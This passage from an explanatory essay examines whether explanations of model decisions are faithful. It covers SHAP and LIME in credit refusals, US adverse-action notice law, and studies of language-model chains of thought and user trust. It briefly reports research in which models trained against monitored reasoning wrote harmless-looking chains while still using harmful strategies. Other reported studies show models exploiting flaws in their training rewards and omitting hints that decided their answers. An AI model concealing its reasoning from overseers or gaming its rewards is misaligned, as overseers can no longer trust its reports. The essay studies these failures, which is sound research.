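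LIME would also have produced SHAP's numbers if it had weighted all 16 possible copies equally. The same method can therefore give two different sets of main reasons for one refusal, depending on a weighting that the applicant never sees.

Real credit models have more inputs, so a short list omits more. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examined SHAP explanations of 100 cases from a credit-risk model. The top five inputs received 67.4% of the total attribution, so a list of five would leave out nearly a third of it. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their overall top ten inputs but ranked them differently. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh, so even a list of SHAP's top ten would have omitted it.

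### The smallest change

Many different changes to an application might have led to approval, and a counterfactual method has to choose among them. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the usual rule as

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′,

where x is the actual input, x′ is the altered one, f is the model and y′ is the outcome the person wanted. The distance d measures how big the change is, and different definitions of d lead to different explanations.

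The first lender deducted 4 points for an applicant's postcode, 2 for a missed payment and 1 for low income, and refused her because her score was −3. Suppose a method can only replace her details with typical ones. If d is the number of details changed, the method picks the postcode, because changing it alone is enough. If d is the number of points changed, the method picks the missed payment and low income, because together they account for 3 points and the postcode accounts for 4.

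Now suppose the method can also try incomes above the typical level. An income that earned her 2 points would also have got her the loan. This changes only one detail and 3 points, so it is at least as small as the other two changes by either definition. Yet her low income took fewer points off her score than either of the other two problems. If the method gave her only this change, she would learn nothing about the postcode, which took off four times as many points as her income did.

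A small change that alters a model's output does not always explain that output. Browne and Swift point out that researchers also search for such changes to find adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a model fail. For most images in one experiment they cite, changing a single pixel made the model choose a wrong label. That change gives a person no idea why the model chose the original label.

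Designers can also limit the search for counterfactuals to details that the person could realistically change. This makes the advice more useful, but it rules out some factors in advance, however much they affected the decision. If the lender assumes that applicants will not move house, no counterfactual will mention a postcode. Offering several counterfactuals would reveal more, but Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) warn in *Why do explanations fail?* that these may suggest contradictory actions and confuse people.

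### How often explanations disagree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four benchmarks. The researchers measured how similarly the methods ranked the inputs, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median similarity was below 0.5, even between methods that people treat as interchangeable.

*GRANITE* (2026) identifies two main sources of disagreement. Methods differ in how they treat joint effects, as in the example of credit history and utilisation, and in how they treat inputs that tend to occur together. If people in a certain postcode usually have low incomes, some methods will assign importance to the postcode for what it reveals about income, while others will do so only if the model uses the postcode.

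*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of the disagreement between attribution methods is expected, because they calculate different things. Bove and colleagues agree that LIME and SHAP can give different explanations that are both faithful. This is a reasonable defence of the methods, but it doesn't help someone who receives a list of "main reasons" without being told what the ranking measures.

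Explanations also depend on which model the lender uses. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP explanations from pairs of models that had made the same prediction about the same case. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three inputs was different, and in 8.0% all three were. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ, so these differences are not a fault in SHAP. But even when two models would refuse the same people, the lender's choice between them determines which reasons those people are given.

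When two short explanations of the same model output list different factors as important, each omits something the other includes. Finding out whether an omitted factor was decisive requires changing that factor and running the model again, because the disagreement alone doesn't show this.

### An experiment with law students

People can also use post-hoc methods to hide a model's bias. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested how such explanations affect trust in a program that advises judges on bail. U.S. judges should release a defendant before trial only if the defendant seems unlikely to flee or commit another crime.

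The researchers showed 47 law students a list of 37 facts about defendants and asked which ones a program should use. The students most wanted it to use previous jail time and missed court dates, and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a program that did the opposite, and its predictions were right about 83% of the time.

In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the program's actual rules or one of three explanations. All three explanations matched the program's outputs in at least 97% of cases. The students then said whether they would trust the program enough to put it into use.

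| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail time and missed court dates | Match with the program | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the difference between 70% and 88% may mean little. But the effect of leaving out race and gender is much too large to dismiss that way, and it fits the reasons the students gave for their answers. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw explanation 1 or 3 trusted the program anyway. Six other students could ask for further explanations, such as how the program treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted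 it.

Explanation 3 left out race and gender and cited two facts that the program ignored. Its close match with the program's outputs did not reveal this, because other facts about a defendant can be correlated with race. The researchers designed the explanations to mislead, so the experiment is evidence of how an omission can affect people's trust, but not of how often ordinary methods omit such factors by accident.

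### The principal reasons for refusing credit

US law requires lenders to make this kind of selection. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses someone credit must tell them the "principal reasons" or how to obtain them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, there is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender used, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason.

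The interpretation puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. A lender that counted the age of the applicant's car must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that the length was too short.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB warned lenders that using a complicated algorithm did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons for their decisions. It added in a note that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to check them. The CFPB withdrew the circular in 2025, and in April 2026 it also removed the "effects test", which concerned practices with discriminatory results, whatever their intent. Shanklin and colleagues report that neither step changed the duty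 to give reasons, and the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists notices of those reasons among the subjects it covers.

The law does not precisely define a "principal" reason. The official interpretation accepts various methods and describes two. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among all applicants, or with the average among those who scored at or just above the passing mark. Under either method, the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

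These two methods can disagree about the first lender's applicant. As before, suppose that four in ten applicants share her postcode and one in ten has missed a payment. The postcode lowers many applicants' scores towards the cutoff, so suppose also that, among those who barely passed, three-quarters live there and one in ten has missed a payment.

| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, those who barely passed | Shortfall |
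|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | −4 | −1.6 | 2.4 | −3 | 1 |
| Missed payment | −2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

The postcode comes first in the comparison with all applicants, and the missed payment in the comparison with those who barely passed. Both methods comply with the regulation. This lender could list all three of the applicant's problems, but a lender whose model deducts points for dozens of factors has to leave most of them out.

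### A bank's way of choosing reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for more complex models. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe it as follows:

1. Choose a reference, which is the profile of an applicant whom the model would approve.
2. Find the difference between the refused applicant's score and the reference's.
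3. Switch the factors from the reference's values to the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each factor with its average effect.
4. Report the factors with the most credit.

This is SHAP's calculation with one approved profile in place of the average applicant. Shanklin and colleagues report that the bank later applied for a patent on it.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. Their model used ten inputs and refused anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 25%. One refused applicant had a predicted chance of 85.8%. Of the total attribution, 31.3% went to the number of accounts on which she had recently fallen behind, 28.9% to the amount she currently owed in late payments, and 26.5% to her short credit history. A notice listing only the top two reasons would have mentioned late payments twice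 and left out her short credit history.

The researchers therefore grouped inputs that measured much the same thing. Late payments together received 75.7% and credit history 30.2%. The total exceeds 100% because other factors counted in her favour. However, grouping can hide details. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that when a group of inputs about card debt receives a large share, the lender cannot tell from that share whether to cite a high balance, a low credit limit or high utilisation.

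Shanklin and colleagues examined whether the purpose of the notices justifies two of the procedure's choices, the first of which is the reference profile. They argue that it should be close to the cutoff, because the applicant needs to know where she fell short of qualifying. Nair and colleagues allow this but used a much stronger profile in their demonstration, with a predicted default chance of only 1.6%.

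This matters for another of their applicants, who narrowly failed with a predicted chance of default of 29.4%. The model's scores are log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is that chance. On this scale she missed the cutoff by about 0.22, but the procedure divided up the whole difference of 3.24 between her and the reference. Over nine-tenths of that difference was irrelevant to whether she qualified. The largest share went to the length of her credit history, which she can increase only by waiting. Her recent credit inquiries came second with 1.01, more than four times the amount she missed by.

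A reference near the cutoff also has a drawback, because a lender can keep a factor out of its notices by choosing a reference that shares that factor with the applicant. The choice of foil allows the same omission.

The second choice is to divide joint effects equally, and Shanklin and colleagues find that the law does not settle whether this is right. Dividing them avoids counting the same 4 points twice. But the regulation does not define the principal reasons as the factors with the largest shares, and the notices are also meant to help people correct mistakes. In the example of the four risk factors, a notice with two reasons would cite late payments and inquiries. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's credit record were wrong, she would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would have got her the loan.

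Ranking factors by the effect of removing each one would solve that problem but create another. If either of two problems is enough for a penalty, as under the second lender's rule, neither would get any credit when an applicant has both. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule that works in both cases. They conclude that anyone who uses the bank's ranking needs to explain why an equal division should decide which reasons people hear.

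### Models that need no separate explanation

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged lenders, courts and others who make high-stakes decisions to avoid the problem by using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. According to Jacovi and Goldberg's summary, she holds that a model designed to be readable offers more faithful explanations than a separate explanation method can.

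The bail experiment gives her some support. The program that used race and gender was a readable set of rules, and nearly everyone who saw those rules rejected it. The students were misled only when they saw an explanation instead of the program.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be verified. Some language-processing networks calculate attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the next step. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation of the network's output until experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that explanations from supposedly interpretable models should be tested in the same way as post-hoc ones.

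A less drastic option is to restrict what a complex model can learn. Nair and colleagues required that, for six of the ten inputs, including late payments, a worse record could never lower the predicted risk. Without such a rule, a model might penalise someone for having too few late payments, and an honest notice giving that reason would make no sense. The restricted model was no less accurate. It scored 0.797 on new cases, compared with 0.787 for an unrestricted model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

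Even when a model is readable, someone or something must select which reasons to report. The model with four risk factors is only a few lines long, yet SHAP's top two reasons left out both decisive factors. Nair and colleagues observe that choosing reasons is simple when a model adds up separate contributions, but difficult as soon as two inputs interact. A readable model lets a regulator check the chosen reasons against the rules, but an applicant who receives only the notice cannot do this.

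## Language models explaining themselves

LIME and SHAP calculate their explanations from a model's outputs, so if an explanation leaves out a decisive factor, someone can trace the omission to a formula or a setting. A language model explains itself without such a formula, generating its reasons one word at a time as it does any other text. Those reasons read fluently whether or not they are true.

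### What the training rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. The many human explanations in this text tend to cite causes that are unusual, controllable or familiar. Developers then adjust the model towards responses that human raters prefer. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that both stages favour plausibility, because imitating human text makes explanations sound human by default and raters reward whatever seems coherent to them. They also suggest that rewarding approval could work against faithfulness, but they did not test this.

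Raters cannot reward faithfulness directly, because they see only the text. Suppose a language model assesses loans and relies heavily on postcodes. It writes two explanations of the same refusal, one citing the postcode and the other a missed payment. A rater will probably prefer the second, and training will then make such explanations more common without reducing how much the model relies on postcodes.

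Barez and colleagues describe a similar result from a team led by Bowen Baker, which rewarded models partly for chains of thought that showed no sign of misbehaviour. The models learned to write harmless-looking chains while still using the harmful strategies.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a model could report its reasons accurately even if training encouraged it to, because the model has no access to the process that generates its outputs. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer, in which case the model explains a decision it would not otherwise have made. Both points are reasons to expect unfaithful explanations, but only experiments can show how common they are.

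### Early tests

Some of the first evidence came from a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues summarise. The researchers added a bias to multiple-choice questions without changing what the questions asked. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples whose correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on new questions, but their chains of thought never mentioned it. When the bias pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the models still wrote detailed arguments for those answers.

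Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this kind of test with a question about whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is implausible (option A) or plausible (option B). The model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player of Silva's skill could certainly take one. After the researchers swapped the two labels, the model chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers and defenders usually take throws, not midfielders like Silva. Both explanations are about football, although only the order of the options had changed. One pair of answers could differ by chance, so a proper test needs many questions.

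Tamera Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, altered the chain of thought instead of the question. They cut the chain off at various points, asked for an answer immediately, and checked how often it matched the answer the model gave after the full chain. Their score is the share of answers that did not match, averaged over the cutoff points. If 90% of answers match at every cutoff, the score is 0.1. A low score suggests that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote its reasons. They also inserted mistakes into the chain to see whether the answer changed.

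These tests measure whether the model needed its chain of thought, not whether the chain is accurate. A chain the model didn't need can still be accurate, just as a shopkeeper may see at a glance that a bill is wrong and then correctly explain the error.

Some chains contradict themselves without any interference from researchers. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found models that made a mistake in one step and later used the correct value without comment. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, when it adds up the three sides. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong total, so the model must have found the 13 in some other way. A careful reader can notice this contradiction, whereas nothing in the throw-in explanations points to the order of the options.

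### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They added a hint to a question, such as a statement that the answer was C, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the figure for the test under 20%. By either account, most of the chains of thought left out the hint that had changed the answer. Many also justified the hinted answer with arguments about the subject matter, so a reader would have thought those arguments had decided it.

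Other studies found very different rates. James Chua and Owain Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Young studied 12 models and found rates between about 70% and 83%, depending on how he judged the chains of thought. The studies used different models, hints and judges, so the higher rates do not show that models have improved.

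Zaman and Srivastava think hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. They also point out that the tests can be too lenient, because a chain of thought that mentions the hint may still leave out other important factors or include steps that had no effect on the answer.

Researchers have also looked for the hint's influence inside the model. A probe is a small program trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal numbers. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted whether a model would use a hint before it wrote any reasoning. They did as well as a second language model that read the whole chain of thought, and probes run after the chain was finished did better still. The first model's internal state therefore held information about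 the hint that the second model could not get from the text. The early probes might have succeeded by detecting that a question was too hard for the model to answer without help, so their success does not prove that the model had already decided to use the hint.

### Adding 36 and 59

Another 2025 study by Anthropic researchers traced some of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. One process inside the model estimated the size of the sum, using a stored pattern for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. The estimate was about 92, and the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

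Nobody had given the model a misleading hint, and it had no obvious reason to hide its method. The researchers' explanation is that it learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add through parameter adjustments that made its answers more accurate. Nothing in the training required the description to match the method.

In a more worrying case from the same study, the model had to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, which it could not do reliably without a calculator. When the user suggested that the answer was 4, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The researchers found that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. On an easier problem that involved the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root, and it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. A reader who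 saw only the two chains of thought could not have told that only one reported a real calculation.

### Parallel processing and sequential words

Barez and colleagues argue that such mismatches arise partly because a language model processes information in many components at the same time. When it divides 24 by 3, some components may recall the answer as a fact while others recognise the 8 times table or carry out the division. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can capture at most one of these routes because it is a single sequence of words. It will therefore tend to leave out others, including some that affected the answer.

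They also cite evidence that models can reach the same answer in more than one way. In one of their examples, a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12 because 144 = 12 × 12. Deleting that step does not change the answer, which suggests that the written step had little effect.

The premise about parallel processing is well supported, though Barez and his co-authors acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from small models. The inference from parallel processing to unfaithful explanations is weaker, because a sequence of words can describe simultaneous events. Claude could have given a short reply that was faithful to both processes by saying that it had estimated the sum at a little over 90 and separately worked out that it ended in 5. What Claude had learned from human text explains the schoolbook answer better than any limit on what sentences can express.

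The argument gives a good reason to expect chains of thought to be incomplete. But Barez and his co-authors think a faithful chain only has to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they are related, not report every computation. They classify the addition example as a loss of detail, not a falsehood, which seems generous if the model never carried a 1.

Deleting a step also gives ambiguous evidence, as did the second lender's refusal of an applicant with both a missed payment and high debts. If the answer stays the same, the model could still have used the written step originally and reached the answer another way once the step was gone. Barez and his co-authors add that deleting a step may produce text unlike anything the model would write, so even a changed answer can be hard to interpret.

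A further objection is that on hard problems the chain of thought is part of the computation. A model takes in its earlier output before producing each word, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. If chains are used this way, they should matter more on hard tasks than on easy ones. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that they do, based on tests of whether a model's continuation followed errors inserted into its chain of thought. In work by Baker's team, chains also exposed models that were exploiting flaws in their training tasks to earn rewards.

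However, a chain of thought can help a model for reasons unrelated to its content. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering let models solve problems they had previously failed. In another, models that learned from corrupted reasoning did about as well as models that learned from correct reasoning. The extra text apparently let the models do more computation. So even when a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, the chain may not accurately describe how the model reached it.

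### Predicting a model from its explanations

The tests described so far check for failures. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and their co-authors argue that these tests become less informative as models improve, because newer models are less likely to follow misleading hints or make mistakes in their reasoning. They quote Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable tests dedicated to the faithfulness of the model's reasoning.

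Their own test measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. Another language model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer but not the explanation. It predicts how the first model will answer a similar question.
3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
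4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

They call the result the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30 ≈ 0.27, which means they reduced its errors by 27%. The same 8-point improvement from a starting accuracy of 0.90 would be a gain of 0.80, because there were fewer errors to correct. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

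The researchers used five predictors to test 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. The two questions in a pair usually described real cases from the data and differed in no more than two features.

Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, for gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain varied from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes, and some models' explanations gave no measurable help on some datasets. Language models sometimes answer the same question differently, so no explanation could make them fully predictable, but this accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B's explanations gave a gain of 35.6%, whereas a predictor given the model's most likely answer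 to every question would have achieved 77.8%.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of its source, so the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
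| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than an outside model's in every model family, even when the outside model was stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is small, though, since an outside model's explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. It also might not require a model to observe its own computations. If training leads a model to give a lot of weight to age when it diagnoses heart disease, the same training may lead it to write about age. Its explanations would then fit its behaviour better than an outside model's would.

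The researchers called an explanation highly misleading if it led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. In one example from GPT-5.2, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, and anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted the second answer wrongly. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

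Most of the misleading explanations did not look like a model concealing a bias, though this case does. When models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more likely to be highly misleading if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers think the main problem is that models have difficulty describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

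### Whether larger models explain themselves better

In the same study, the gain rose with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a stronger effect using a different test. Models had to edit a text so that their own answer about it would change, and the researchers then checked whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edited texts remained close to the originals. However, Barez and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models gave less faithful explanations. These tests measure different things, since a model can predict which edit would change its answer without being able to describe how it reached that answer.

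Training may also help. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes an analysis of Olmo 3, whose developers released copies from several stages of training. The model's explanations seemed to become more faithful during the later stages, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. This is some evidence against the idea that training for approval makes explanations less faithful. The researchers also cite studies in which further training made models better at reporting internal information, and they propose rewarding models for a high gain. But training a model to improve on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its results on others, as Sun found with chains of thought.

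### How both findings can hold

Self-explanations can help an observer predict a model and still omit decisive factors. One reason is that the gain in prediction is averaged over cases. Suppose a predictor is right in 70 of 100 cases without explanations and 78 with them. The explanations might have corrected 15 predictions and spoiled 7. The gain would still be 0.27, because the net effect is to remove 8 of the original 30 errors, but anyone facing one of those 7 cases would have been better off without the explanation.

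The gain also depends on what differs between the two questions. A language model might refuse a loan partly because of the applicant's postcode, but mention only her low income and a missed payment in its explanation. Researchers who use the explanation to predict the model's decisions about other applicants from the same postcode may be right every time. Their predictions will start to fail when they include applicants from elsewhere. The hint studies deliberately varied something that the explanations tended to leave out. The 7,000 pairs varied medical, financial and personal details, so researchers could have missed the influence of something like the order of the options.

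An explanation can also predict a model's answers well and be wrong about the steps, as Claude's schoolbook account of addition was.

Self-explanations are therefore better evidence of how a model will treat similar, ordinary cases than of whether something improper influenced it. The researchers who measured the gain warn that an average may not be enough when safety depends on the worst case. They also do not know whether their results would hold for a model with a reason to misreport its reasoning.

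### How well people explain themselves

People are often wrong about their own reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a 1931 experiment that resembles the hint tests. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and make it swing. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had first seen a different, useless hint, and all of them credited that one and denied that the real hint had played any part.

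In one of their own experiments, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost all denied that it had mattered. In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Word pairs like this one doubled the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students tended to give other reasons, for example that their mothers used Tide.

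Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own reasoning, they often do not observe it but rely on general beliefs about what usually causes what. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by asking women to read a job applicant's file. The researchers had varied five details in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed what effect such details would have.

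For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the women's reports correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. For how much the women liked her, their reports correlated at −0.31 with the actual effects, and the outsiders were about equally inaccurate. The women seemed to be right only when the common belief was right. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outside observer's guess. Replacing a model's explanations with those of models from another family is a similar test, and the models passed it by a small margin.

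The human evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They acknowledge that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have been right to think something else mattered more. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stockings experiment confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might know that she compared the weave of each pair without knowing why the last one seemed best. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it is little help to someone who wants an explanation, because they are asking about causes.

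Newer experiments have also found that people report their own decision processes more accurately than older experiments suggested. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants chose between options with several attributes and reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of the participants also correctly identified the method they had used to choose, two to three times the rate expected by chance.

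If people often explain themselves by citing plausible causes, a model that imitates their explanations will learn to do the same, which may be another reason for models' errors. An unfaithful explanation need not be a lie, since the shoppers presumably believed what they said about the stockings.

Barez and colleagues argue that it is fair to expect more of language models than of people, for three reasons. First, in important matters, a person's account can be checked against evidence such as official documents, while people often use chains of thought without checking them. Second, training can teach a model to hide its objectives, but people are not normally trained to separate what they say from what they think. Third, researchers are free to inspect a model's internal workings, while law and morality limit how they can examine a person's thoughts.

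The point about training is the least convincing, since many people learn to hide their motives without formal training. The point about inspection is stronger, and it applies even to someone who cannot interpret a model's internal numbers. A lender can give its model the same application, changed only to show a clean payment record, and see whether the decision changes. The lender cannot run this test as cleanly on a loan officer, who may remember the first application.

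## Persuading and informing: experiments on users

Most people who receive an AI's answer with an explanation can't rerun the model to check the explanation, but they still have to decide whether to accept the answer. Experiments can measure whether the explanation helps them decide by counting how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. An explanation persuades if it raises both rates together, and informs if it widens the gap between them, which measures how well users discriminate between right and wrong answers.

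Suppose a user accepts or rejects each of many answers from an AI. She judges correctly when she accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Gap | Her accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | Her accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 55% | 58% |
| Persuasive explanation | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 55% | 64% |
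| Off-putting explanation | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 55% | 52% |
| Informative explanation | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 65% | 68% |

If the AI is usually right, persuading the user to accept more of its answers makes her more accurate, even if she is no better at spotting its mistakes. Researchers therefore often make the AI wrong half the time. Her accuracy is then 50% plus half the gap between how often she accepts right answers and how often she accepts wrong ones, so it rises only if she gets better at telling them apart. The off-putting explanation reduces over-reliance from 50% to 40%, but only by making her reject more answers, both right and wrong.

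Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) drew a similar distinction in *HIVE*, which tested four methods for explaining image classifiers with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four predictions for the same image and used the explanations to pick the right one. The researchers hid the category names so people could not rely on their own knowledge. Participants picked correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations evidently contained some information, but much less than people's confidence in them suggested.

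### Five ways to present an exam answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the kinds of explanation that chatbot users see. They wanted participants who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the test problems themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates and assigned 25 to each of five groups. Each participant saw eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with four right and four wrong answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1. Participants said whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

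One group saw only the problems and answers. Each of the others also saw one of the following:

- R1's full chain of thought;
- a summary of that chain, written by another language model;
- a one-sided explanation, in which a third model argued that the answer was correct;
- a two-sided explanation, in which that third model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

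The last column below gives what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Group | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% | 43.6% |
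| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(Some accuracy figures in the body of the paper differ from these by about a point. The ones here come from its appendix and match the acceptance rates.)

The results do not support the abstract's sharp contrast between types of explanation. According to the abstract, only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, while chains of thought and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The two-sided group did accept the fewest wrong answers, but the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was just as wide in the chain-of-thought group. That group accepted right answers 14.6 points more often than people who saw only the answer, and wrong answers no more often, so the chain of thought informed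 them by the definition above.

One-sided explanations came closest to pure persuasion because they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though by 13.6 points for right answers and only 3.8 points for wrong ones. The paper states that only the two-sided group both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, but the summary group also did both, by small margins.

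The introduction reports that chains of thought and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but the answer-only group had the highest rate of false trust. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, because of which they could hardly judge an answer on its own. They are probably right, and if so, every kind of explanation helped the participants at least a little.

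In the appendix's comparisons with each of the other groups, the two-sided group was significantly more accurate than the answer-only group (p = 0.032, meaning that a difference this large would arise about 3% of the time if the explanations had no effect), but its accuracy did not differ significantly from the chain-of-thought group's (p = 0.933). The two-sided group accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than the one-sided group (p = 0.017), but not significantly fewer than the answer-only group (p = 0.156).

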